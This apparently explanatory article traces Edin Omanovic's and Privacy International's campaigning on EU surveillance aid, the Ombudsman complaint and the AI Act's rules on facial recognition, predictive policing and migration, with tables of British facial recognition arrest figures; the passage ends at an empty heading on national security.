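# Edin Omanovic and Privacy International on the EU AI Act: biometrics, migration and policing

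## Omanovic's work on surveillance and borders before the AI Act

Edin Omanovic is a researcher and campaigner on surveillance technology who served as advocacy director of Privacy International (PI), a London human rights group that investigates how governments and companies watch people. PI and many other organisations tried to shape the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, during negotiations from 2021 to 2024. They wanted the law to ban facial recognition in public places and software that predicts who will commit crimes, and to protect migrants from AI at borders. Omanovic appears to have made no public statement on the AI Act, facial recognition or predictive policing, so the record for that debate consists of PI's own papers and the joint letters it signed. He worked on the trade in surveillance equipment and European funding for it abroad, and several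 of PI's later arguments about AI first appear in that work.

An undated profile on about:intel, an online forum on intelligence policy, lists the security industry, biometrics, migration, border controls and security aid among his fields. Before joining Privacy International (PI), he worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where he focused on preventing illicit trafficking. He had probably left PI by late November 2026, when its staff page, *People*, listed neither him nor anyone else with the title of advocacy director.

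His early work at PI was closer to investigation than to lobbying. *Meet the privacy activists who spy on the surveillance industry*, a Splinter profile from around 2015, describes Omanovic, who was born in Bosnia and raised in Scotland, designing business cards and a website for a fake company. He hoped to use the cards to get into trade shows that usually admit only officials and police, and to collect sales brochures there. PI had about 1,400 such files by then, on products such as spyware for home computers and devices that intercept mobile phones. The group did not oppose surveillance as such. Its head of communications, Michael Rispoli, told the reporter that governments need to keep people safe but must do so within human rights and the rule of law.

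PI was also advising members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, on rules for exporting this equipment. The Commission proposed new rules in 2016, and Omanovic, then a research officer, responded in a statement for Privacy International. He welcomed the aim. More than half of the surveillance companies PI had identified were based in the EU, and a regulation would bind every member state. But the proposal came five years after the Arab uprisings, when it emerged that several authoritarian states had relied on European spying technology. The Commission had also narrowed its definition of "cyber-surveillance" technology after lobbying by industry and national governments. Omanovic thought the process was so technical and so remote from the people affected that organised interests, including civil society, could easily sway it. The EU adopted the new export rules only in 2021, and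 the AI Act later did not ban the export of surveillance AI.

Omanovic raised the same worry during the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, when governments were collecting phone location data to enforce lockdowns, he told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Rights Groups*, that the wave of surveillance was "even surpassing how governments across the world responded to 9/11". ScheerPost's *The End of Privacy* (2020) included a fuller version of his argument, which he had originally given to CNN. He accepted that people wanted to help health authorities fight the virus, but he objected to security agencies using the moment for "a data grab" and to an industry that saw a chance to make surveillance look normal.

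### European aid and surveillance equipment

Omanovic's best-documented campaign concerned EU aid to police, border and intelligence agencies outside the Union. On 10 November 2020 Privacy International (PI) published hundreds of internal EU documents on the training and equipment that EU bodies had given these agencies. According to PI's *Surveillance Disclosures Show Urgent Need for Reforms to EU Aid Programmes*, the group filed ten requests under the EU's access-to-documents law in September 2019, then negotiated with the bodies concerned for a year. PI asked about transfers of personal data, technology, training, money and help with drafting laws.

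Much of the money came from the EU Trust Fund for Africa, which the EU and its partners set up in 2015, mostly with development aid, to address the causes of irregular migration. According to Privacy International's *Borders Without Borders*, the fund allocated €11.5 million to Niger for drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher, which imitates a phone mast so that every mobile phone nearby connects to it and its operator can track or intercept them. In a letter to four members of the Commission, Privacy International (2020) treated the equipment as delivered, but Bacchi (2020), in *EU criticised over surveillance aid in nations where privacy at risk*, reported that it was unclear whether Niger had received the IMSI catcher. EU documents gave the equipment's purpose as fighting human trafficking and illegal migration. PI objected that Niger had no law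 on the use of such equipment, so little would stop the authorities from using it on people other than smugglers.

Civipol, a French security company, was developing biometric identity systems for Ivory Coast, at €30 million, and Senegal, at €28 million. These systems register people by fingerprints or other bodily features. The Commission presented the projects as modernising civil registries, which can benefit people who have no papers. But the Ivorian project was also justified in writing as a way to help identify Ivorians living irregularly in Europe and make it easier to send them back.

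Bacchi also describes cheaper training programmes, which taught Algerian officers to gather information on social media from fake accounts and Moroccan officers to extract data from mobile phones. Frontex, the EU's border agency, taught the Libyan coast guard how to secure evidence from electronic devices and take fingerprints, including from children. The risk assessment for that course did not mention that it might contribute to human rights abuses, although there was already evidence that Libyan authorities beat migrants on board vessels. In Jordan, the EU approved an €11 million project for border posts and "specialised investigation techniques" before anyone had specified the equipment, which was to be "defined at inception phase".

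PI and the 13 organisations that signed its letter with it asked the Commission to withhold EU support for surveillance or identity systems from any country without a clear and effective law on their use, and to provide none anywhere before a risk assessment. They also asked for more scrutiny by the European Parliament, an end to the Trust Fund when its term ran out in 2020, and a new fund to help countries write privacy laws and strengthen the courts and regulators that enforce them. Bacchi quotes Omanovic as saying that activists, journalists and people "just looking for better lives" already faced unaccountable surveillance agencies, and that instead of helping them "this 'aid' risks doing the very opposite".

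PI's case rests on two claims that return in its work on AI. One is that governments use migration policy to justify building surveillance that they would find harder to defend on other grounds. Since 2015, PI argued, European governments had wanted their neighbours to stop people before they reached the Union, so they paid for the means to track them. But a government that has a phone interceptor or a national fingerprint database for border control can use it on anyone, including political opponents. PI saw a similar pattern inside Europe. Its *Communities at risk* describes a 2018 Austrian law that made asylum seekers hand over their phones so that officials could check where they had been, and comparable powers in Denmark, Norway and Britain.

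The other claim is that authorities get the tools before safeguards are in place. The evidence for this is stronger, because the documents show what the EU paid for and taught, and the Commission did not dispute that it went ahead without first requiring EU-standard laws. The evidence on misuse is more circumstantial. PI pointed to a crackdown on activists in Niger and to the use of similar tools against dissidents elsewhere, but in its published account it did not trace a particular EU-funded device to a particular abuse. This is partly because nobody was checking. The Commission told PI that the Trust Fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used the tools after a project ended.

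### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

On 19 October 2021 PI and five other groups, including Access Now and the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Their argument was narrower than the campaign's. They asked the Ombudsman to confirm that EU bodies must assess human rights risks before transferring surveillance capabilities, and to rule that the failure to do so was maladministration.

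Privacy International's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman under Article 228 TFEU* sets out the correspondence behind this. PI had asked the EU bodies for any prior assessments, and those that answered either appeared to have none or refused to release them. In October 2019 the Commission had written that it had "no obligation or need" to do a data protection impact assessment for Trust Fund projects. Similarly, it said that its contract for an EU-funded wiretapping system in Bosnia and Herzegovina covered only the purchase of the equipment, and that the Bosnian authorities were responsible for complying with data protection law. When the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in November 2021, PI's Ilia Siatitsa told Access Now that the Commission had been "reluctant to respond" to basic questions about the effects of its projects.

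The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact* records the Commission's argument that no rule obliged it to do a separate human rights assessment and that it considered human rights throughout anyway. According to the Commission, each project began with an analysis of the country's legal framework. Experts then reviewed the "action document", which sets out the proposed project, and a committee of donor governments had to approve it. The Commission said it could suspend funding if abuses occurred, but could not force a partner country to adopt EU-standard law as a condition of support. It also said the main responsibility for human rights lay with that country's government. This last point was the main disagreement, as the complainants replied that whoever hands over a capability shares responsibility for what it makes possible.

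Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman, decided the case on 28 November 2022, and the complainants announced the result a week later. She found that the Commission had not properly informed itself of the risks. She did not consider whether the EU should have transferred the technology at all. Her team reviewed 20 projects and found only three action documents that named a concrete risk to human rights and proposed a way to reduce it. The sections on risk dealt mostly with logistics. The donor committee might have as little as five working days to read a proposal. The threat to suspend funding came too late because it applied only after violations had happened, and it apparently could not be used at all for transfers of technology or training. O'Reilly called the lack of a coherent approach a "serious shortcoming".

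O'Reilly made no finding of maladministration. She closed the case with a suggestion that future Trust Fund projects include a human rights assessment, either as a separate document or as a distinct section of the action document. In FIDH's *European Ombudsman finds Commission failed to protect human rights* (2022), a joint press release, PI's Ioannis Kouvakas called the outcome a "landmark decision". Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group and fellow complainant, warned that "just some revised templates" would not give anyone a way to seek redress. Homo Digitalis's reading seems better. The decision supports PI on the timing of safeguards, but it left the Commission free to fund the same equipment after completing a human rights assessment.

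Two related inquiries followed, one into Frontex and one into the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The EEAS case ended in November 2023 with a result that Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries* describes as "mixed". The Ombudsman saw no grounds for further inquiries but suggested that the EEAS assess the human rights impact of an activity at every stage.

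### How the AI Act works and how the EU made it

The main issue in the aid cases was the lack of a duty to assess technology before handing it over. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, creates such duties for AI inside the EU. It is modelled on product safety law and sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do.

Prohibited practices, listed in Article 5 of the Act, are at the top. The Commission's proposal had four: harmful manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, "social scoring" by public authorities, and police use of live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The proposal allowed police several exceptions to the ban on live use. The version adopted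 in 2024 lists eight prohibited practices.

Below them are high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet certain requirements. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, access to public benefits, policing, migration, asylum and border control. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Suppliers must also register most of the listed systems in an EU database. For most of the listed uses, suppliers certify their own compliance, with no outside inspector.

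A third tier carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users, for instance, must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The risk tiers place no new obligations on other systems, such as spam filters.

Under this scheme, a police force can buy a high-risk system once the paperwork is in order, but it cannot buy a prohibited one. The boundaries were open to dispute from the start. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the draft's placement of software that sorts people into categories by their faces in the "limited risk" tier, below systems that identify them. The institute also said that a uniform EU law might override stricter national rules and so reduce existing protection against biometric surveillance.

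Three institutions make an EU law like the AI Act. The Commission writes the proposal, and it published the one for the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each work out their own amendments. In Parliament, committees draft a position and the full chamber votes on it. Governments negotiate the Council's position, largely through officials. The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023.

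Negotiators from the two sides then meet with the Commission in a trilogue to agree on a single text. These talks are private. Campaigners can lobby members of Parliament over published amendments for months, but in the trilogue they depend on leaks and on negotiators willing to talk to them. Governments can also negotiate the removal of a ban that Parliament has already voted for. The trilogue on the AI Act ended with a political deal in December 2023. Parliament and the Council formally adopted the law the following spring, and because it is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state.

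## 2021 and 2022: the calls to ban public facial recognition and predictive policing

The Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 banned live identification by police, with exceptions. Campaigners spent the next two years trying to remove the exceptions and extend the ban to other uses.

The main technology at issue was live facial recognition. A camera films passers-by, and software converts each face into a template, a string of numbers describing its features. The Metropolitan Police in London (the Met) usually runs its cameras from a van parked at a spot agreed in advance. The software compares each template with those of people on a watchlist, which police usually build from custody photographs, and scores each pair for similarity. It has to scan every face in view to find the people on the list. If a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two images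 and decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold finds more people on the watchlist but also produces more false matches.

*Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* (2021), a compilation for a workshop held that month, reproduces the Commission's wording. Police could use a live system where "strictly necessary" to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They could also use it to find suspects in 32 kinds of crime, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. The 32 come from the EU's law on arrest warrants and include murder and terrorism, but also fraud, product piracy and helping people to enter or stay in a country illegally.

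A court or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance, although in urgent cases police could start first and seek approval afterwards. Police also had to limit each use in time and area. They could not use a live system at all unless their country passed a law allowing it, so the ban remained complete in any country without such a law.

The ban covered only live identification by police in physical places. It did not apply to companies or to public authorities acting for purposes other than law enforcement. It also left out "post" identification, in which police take a face from a recording and search for it in a database after "a significant delay". The draft put these searches in the high-risk tier. Two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it, but the draft did not require a court's approval.

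The EU's two data protection authorities thought this distinction made little sense. They are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they asked what a "significant delay" could mean when a system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. They argued that searching footage of a political protest afterwards could deter people from attending as much as a live camera would. They also expected the exception for suspects to leave the rule with little effect, because the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify running the cameras continuously.

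### The case for a full ban

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil society groups, wanted to ban what it called biometric mass surveillance. The coalition's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) defines this as using people's biometric data to watch them in an untargeted or arbitrarily targeted way, and lists PI among the organisations leading the campaign. ITPro's *Petition urges EU regulators to ban biometric mass surveillance* also names PI in the coalition behind the campaign's petition, a European Citizens' Initiative, which the Commission must answer once a million people have signed. The petition had just over 43,500 signatures shortly before the draft AI Act came out, according to an open letter in Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed*.

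In *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation*, published the same day as the draft, the Reclaim Your Face campaign was relieved that the Commission acknowledged that live identification could "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance". But European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network of digital rights groups that worked with the campaign, pointed out in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* that most such surveillance would remain legal.

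In its fullest statement of the case, a response to a British government consultation, Privacy International (2026) argues that police can never use live facial recognition proportionately. Human rights law requires the state to choose the least restrictive means of reaching a legitimate aim, but a live system takes sensitive data from everyone in a public place to find a few people, and nearly all of those scanned are under no suspicion. The EDPB and EDPS made the same objection in 2021 about passengers in airports and stations.

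A related argument concerns anonymity. People in a street can see one another, but they can normally expect nobody to record who they are. Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the heads of the two authorities, said in a joint statement reported by GRC World Forums: "Deploying remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces means the end of anonymity". The loss matters most at protests, which people may avoid if they expect the police to learn their names.

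Privacy International cites Glukhin v. Russia, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2023. After a man demonstrated alone in the Moscow underground, police took images of him from social media and collected footage from station cameras. Several days later, they used live facial recognition to find and arrest him there. The court unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The case also supports critics of the Commission's draft, because the police started with recordings and ended with a live search.

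Campaigners did not think better procedures could solve these problems. A judge can check whether the police have good reason to look for a particular suspect, but that approval does not protect the thousands of other people whose faces the system scans during the search. To be able to search for a missing child at short notice, police also need cameras and a database already in place. Reclaim Your Face says it argued from the beginning that a law full of exceptions could become a "blueprint" for mass surveillance, because no EU country had yet explicitly legalised live public facial recognition.

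The case for a ban depends largely on how serious it is to have one's face scanned briefly if the scan is then deleted. If the scan itself is a serious intrusion, the number of people scanned makes the case strong. If the harm begins only when police keep the data or stop someone, limits on watchlists and retention could prevent much of it. Those limits would do less about the effect on protest, because people can be put off by what they think the police might do with the images, though this effect is hard to measure.

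In a June 2021 opinion, the EDPB and EDPS sided with the campaigners and called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", including use by companies and searches of recordings. The ban would cover faces, voices, fingerprints, DNA, and the way people walk and type. They also wanted to ban most emotion recognition and systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender or political orientation. The opinion was not binding, but it made the campaigners' demand harder to dismiss.

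Some politicians agreed. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, called for a general ban at a 2021 panel because of the risk of errors, hacking and abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn't go far enough*. Parliament also passed a resolution that year against police use of biometric data that "leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022) reminded members of that vote as they prepared amendments to the Act. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, the group signed the letter with Reclaim Your Face and 51 other organisations. PI belonged to Reclaim Your Face, but it is unclear whether it also signed in its own name.

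### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Place-based systems use the times and locations of past crimes to rank streets or map squares by the likelihood of another crime soon. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked areas. Person-based systems use information such as previous arrests or known associates to score how likely individuals are to offend, reoffend or become a victim. The Commission's draft classed police use of person-based forecasts of offending as high-risk, but did not list place-based forecasts that involved no profiling of individuals.

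Police records are a poor guide to crime because they also reflect where officers were looking. If two districts have the same amount of drug dealing but police patrol one twice as heavily, they will probably record more offences there. Predictive software will then rank that district higher and recommend more patrols, which will produce more records for the next forecast. The effect should be weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London who opposes bans, accepts in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that software trained on biased records can mark minority neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. He thinks developers can reduce the problem by using more objective data, such as crowd flows and major events.

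The other main objection is based on the presumption of innocence, and better data would not answer it. Someone with a high risk score may face more stops or closer monitoring for something that has not happened. They have no charge to contest, and the score is based partly on how other people with similar records behaved. The EDPB and EDPS objected on grounds of dignity to a computer classifying a person's future behaviour "independent of one's own free will" and wanted to ban individual risk assessments by police, including for reoffending.

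The argument from the presumption of innocence is much stronger against systems that make predictions about people than against those that make predictions about places. Legally, the presumption protects people facing criminal charges, and sending an extra patrol to a street doesn't charge anyone with a crime. Even when applied to individuals, the argument would also count against courts and parole boards, which have long judged whether offenders are dangerous without using software. The objection to scoring people who have never been convicted is easier to defend.

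Civil society groups made a ban on predictive policing one of their main demands in two joint statements. The first, Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (30 November 2021), had the support of 114 organisations. Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at EDRi, told Computer Weekly that the Act needed "as a minimum" a full ban on biometric identification in public and predictive policing. She also wanted public bodies and companies to assess the effects of AI systems before using them, and people harmed by the systems to have a means of redress. In March 2022 EDRi and Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, led a second statement devoted to predictive systems in policing and criminal justice. It is unclear whether PI signed either statement, so neither is safe evidence of PI's position.

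### The objections to a ban

Gikay mainly objects that bans stop anyone from finding out whether a technology works. If Britain had adopted one, he argues, police would not have made more than 900 arrests with live facial recognition in a year or learned how to use it safely, and nobody would have independently audited how fairly it treats different groups. Campaigners also once opposed CCTV, which many people now consider indispensable for solving crimes. Instead of a ban, Gikay would rule out facial recognition for some offences, require independent approval for the more sensitive deployments and create a regulator that people could complain to.

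He is right that a ban would have prevented police from collecting operational data. But those data cover accuracy and arrests, and much of the campaigners' case depends on neither, because even a system that made no mistakes would scan everybody. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that wants to prohibit most police facial recognition, concedes in *England* (2026) that arguments about biased errors will become less convincing as the technology improves.

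Lilian Edwards, the Newcastle University law professor behind the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that the Act could override stricter national rules, was worried about the ban the Commission had drafted. Biometric Update quotes her view that it was sometimes less strict than existing EU data protection law. The draft partly addressed the warning by letting each country refuse to authorise live police use and by leaving data protection law in force for other biometric identification. But for live police use, it replaced the existing rule on biometric data with its own. Edwards's warning is therefore an argument against a weak ban but not against a full one.

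### What the British figures show

The AI Act does not apply to British police, who use live facial recognition heavily and publish some of the results. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The Met put its false alert rate at 0.0003%, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

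Results elsewhere vary. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* covers van deployments in Westminster, many of them at popular tourist spots. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describe a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, where the Met fixed cameras to lampposts. The weakest result came from London's rail police, whose £320,000 trial did not directly lead to any arrests, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

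| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces | False alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 962 | 3.1 | 10 | Privacy International; BBC News |
| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | Under 1.5 | Not given | Biometric Update |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 3.7 | 1 | Biometric Update; UKPOL |
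| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 0.5 | Not given | Statewatch |
| London rail trial, reported September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Liang |

Across London, the Met made about one arrest for every 3,300 faces scanned. PI considers this few arrests for such a large intrusion. But any search for a few wanted people in a crowd will have a low arrest rate, and the rate depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks past. Someone who passes the cameras every day is also probably counted many times. Statewatch gives a much lower rate for London in the first four months of 2026, 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans, but this is hard to reconcile with the Met's own totals.

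The system does find people the police want. By October 2025 it had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and police had charged or cautioned over 1,000 of those people. But the figures do not show how many of them police would have caught anyway. Of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted on a court warrant, so officers already knew whom they were looking for.

The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. The Met says crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. Police chose the area partly because crime there was high, and unusually high figures often fall on their own. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from facial recognition. According to Statewatch, the Met had not released its full evaluation.

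False alerts are rare, but eight of the ten in the Met's annual figures involved black people. The Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant, and ten cases are too few to tell either way. The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal* reports that tests by the National Physical Laboratory found police facial recognition more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups. The Met says the laboratory found its live system balanced at the thresholds the force uses. None of the published counts include wanted people whom the system missed as they walked past.

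The Record also describes a court case brought by Shaun Thompson, whom officers threatened with arrest near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system mistook him for his brother. He and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and against whom. The court rejected this argument in 2026 and found the policy lawful. It did not rule on PI's larger claim that live facial recognition can never be proportionate, because the claimants had not argued that the technology was illegal in principle.

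### PI's response to the Home Office

In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began consulting on a law for police use of biometrics. In its response, dated February 2026, Privacy International (PI) asks for bans on some uses and strict limits on the rest. It wants to ban live facial recognition and the phone app that lets officers identify someone on the street. PI expects officers to use the app disproportionately against migrants and people who look like migrants, a version of its older argument that surveillance tools spread beyond their original purpose. It also wants to ban "inferential" systems, which claim to detect emotions or intentions from people's faces and movements. These include systems meant to predict a crime from someone's behaviour, but PI does not ask in this response for a ban on forecasts based on police records.

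PI would also bar police from using facial recognition to identify protesters, journalists' sources, whistleblowers or people near polling stations. Any remaining use, mainly searches of recorded images, would need a judge's advance approval and would have to serve one of three purposes, which PI took largely from the AI Act's exceptions for live identification. In urgent cases, a senior officer independent of the investigation could approve a search, with a request to a judge within 48 hours. Police could not search private face databases and would have to publish the number of searches, arrests and misidentifications.

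PI's evidence on watchlists helps explain why it does not trust limits alone for live systems. National police guidance allows forces to include victims and witnesses, and the investigative group Liberty Investigates found hundreds of children on watchlists, some as young as 12. A stricter law could fix these problems, so the case for a complete ban still rests mainly on the scanning of people who are not on a watchlist.

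PI also complained that the Home Office had announced during the consultation a fivefold increase in facial recognition vans, to 50. It feared that the new law would be a "rubber stamp". According to Statewatch, police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time in May 2026, and the government has since promised a bill that would set out when police may use the technology and create a single regulator. The proposed bill is closer to Gikay's approach than to PI's.

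## December 2022 to December 2023: migration, borders and national security

Until late 2022 the campaign for bans dealt mostly with policing inside EU countries. That December, Amnesty International (2022) and others published a letter focused on borders. It addressed how the AI Act should treat "people on the move", the coalition's term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. PI signed with 192 other organisations, according to Privacy International's *Joint statement*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists Access Now, EDRi and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) among the drafters. Omanovic was not among the individuals who also signed.

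Much of the letter built on amendments that several of the same groups had published in May 2022. In *A clear and present danger*, a briefing written to accompany the amendments, Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) pointed out that the Commission's draft did not mention states' international obligations on migration and asylum.

### What the open letter asked for

The signatories wanted to add several uses of AI to the list of prohibited practices, starting with forecasts used to stop migration. These forecasts estimate where people are likely to try to cross a border irregularly. A government that expects departures from a particular stretch of coast can ask the country on the other side to send patrols there. The people those patrols stop may never get to ask for asylum, and some may end up back in danger. The international law principle of non-refoulement forbids states from sending anyone to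 a place where they face persecution, torture or other serious harm. The EU surveillance aid that Omanovic campaigned against served the same policy of stopping people before they arrived.

Governments also use migration forecasts to plan how many beds and caseworkers they will need. Under the letter's proposal, this use would be allowed but classed as high-risk, because a bad forecast could leave new arrivals without shelter or access to an asylum procedure. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but the same software can serve both purposes, and its supplier may not know which one a border agency intends.

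Another ban would have covered automated risk profiling, which rates how likely people are to break the law or threaten security. The EU was planning such checks for everyone who applied for a visa or for ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. The signatories called profiling "inherently discriminatory" because it relies on things people cannot control, or on inferences from their personal characteristics. This resembles the objection to scoring people for future crimes, but it is weaker at a border. Even without software, visa officers have to judge whether an applicant is a security risk, and the signatories did not propose another way to do it. Their complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, since people cannot contest a score they do not know exists.

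The letter's signatories also asked for bans on emotion recognition and on biometric categorisation, which sorts people by characteristics such as ethnicity. AI "lie detectors" are supposed to infer from someone's face or voice whether they are telling the truth, and other software picks out "suspicious" people by their appearance. The signatories called lie detectors pseudo-scientific and said these tools would automate racial suspicion. An error could do serious harm in an asylum interview, where the outcome often depends on whether an official believes the applicant. People describing violence may look distressed or detached for reasons unrelated to honesty.

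The last of the bans was on remote biometric identification at borders and in and around detention centres. The signatories feared that authorities would scan border areas to deter people and intercept them before they could claim asylum.

In the letter, the signatories asked only for high-risk status for other technology. This included the handheld fingerprint scanners that police use for identity checks, which the signatories said encourage officers to stop people who look foreign. It also included drones and thermal cameras, which can help border guards carry out pushbacks, forcing people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. High-risk status seems a poor remedy for pushbacks. It requires a system to be accurate, documented and open to human oversight, but a thermal camera that meets these requirements will be at least as effective at finding people to push back as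 one that does not.

The letter's demand on databases concerned an exemption in the draft for AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems. AI in place by a cut-off date was exempt unless a later change in the law significantly altered its design or purpose. These systems include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, the Schengen Information System, which circulates police and border alerts, and ETIAS. Together they were to have capacity for over 300 million records, and the EU was considering adding facial images to Eurodac. The letter argued that the exemption would give people weaker protection because of their migration status. This was probably its strongest point. Lawmakers often exempt existing products from new rules because refitting them is expensive, but that reason was weaker for ETIAS, which was not yet running.

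The signatories also wanted authorities to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before using it, publish the result and repeat the assessment while the system was in use. PI had already argued that EU bodies should not send surveillance equipment abroad without a similar assessment. Under the signatories' proposals, authorities would have to register their use of AI for migration in a public database. People affected would be able to demand an explanation, complain and obtain a remedy, and public interest groups would be able to act for them.

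### The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition

In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, organisers trace the collaboration behind the letter to 2020, when EDRi began coordinating civil society groups on the coming AI law. A working group on migration collected cases of harm, drafted joint amendments and lobbied together. At first it met as needed and had no fixed membership. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now says the groups organised more formally because migration touched so many parts of the Act, and because some policymakers and even some digital rights campaigners told them it was not a digital rights issue.

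Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* announced the coalition's website on 9 February 2023, while two European Parliament committees were discussing which practices to ban. Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab led the site. EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* also lists PI, Statewatch, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis, the Border Violence Monitoring Network and three academics as members.

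PI belonged to the coalition and signed its letters. It was not among the organisations that launched the website or in the core group that later steered the work. No published account credits it with drafting any particular demand.

### Parliament's position and the September letter

Amnesty International (2023) dates the committees' vote to 11 May 2023. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports that the full Parliament adopted the same text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The votes on biometrics were closer, with margins of between 38 and 94 votes according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to remove or weaken the bans on public facial recognition, although its negotiators had agreed to the committee deal.

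Parliament banned all live biometric identification in public spaces. It also banned scraping images to build facial recognition databases, and searching recordings, except by police with a court's approval. The table compares its position with the open letter's main demands.

| Demand in the open letter | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Ban forecasts used to stop migration | No ban, but forecasting became high-risk |
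| Ban risk profiling of people on the move | No |
| Ban emotion recognition | Yes for police, border authorities, employers and education |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Yes for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity |
| Ban remote biometric identification at borders | No specific ban; unclear how far the general one reached |
| Make border surveillance and biometric identification high-risk | Yes |
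| Require impact assessments | Yes, but Parliament rejected stronger ones |
| Give people redress | Explanations and complaints for those affected, but no complaints by public interest groups |

Sarah Chander of EDRi, quoted in EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023), said the EU was creating "a two-tiered AI regulation" with less protection for migrants. After the Act had passed, Alyna Smith of PICUM told the European AI & Society Fund that she was proud of Parliament's position, which had reflected many of the coalition's demands. The table partly supports both views. Parliament mostly agreed to bans that the wider campaign against biometric surveillance also wanted, and refused those that applied only to migration. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued that the general bans also protected people on the move, but EDRi doubted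 it.

Negotiations with the Council began almost as soon as Parliament voted. In September 2023, PI and more than 100 other organisations and academics wrote to the negotiators. Their letter, reproduced in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023), repeated the migration demands and went further than Parliament on policing by calling for a complete ban on remote biometric identification, including searches of recordings, and a ban on predictive policing aimed at places as well as people.

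An annex compared the rival texts article by article and showed how much they differed. The Council's text did not count border areas as publicly accessible spaces, so even a total ban on live facial recognition in such spaces would not have applied there. It would also have exempted police and migration authorities, and their suppliers, from registering the authorities' high-risk systems in the public database. Police have good reasons to keep some of their methods secret, but if a system is not in the database, a lawyer or journalist may have no way to find out that it exists, which makes the other rights in the Act hard to use.

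The annex also backed Parliament's proposal to ban the export of any system illegal in the EU. The proposal was close to Omanovic's old concern that European companies were selling surveillance equipment to authoritarian states.

### The dispute over national security

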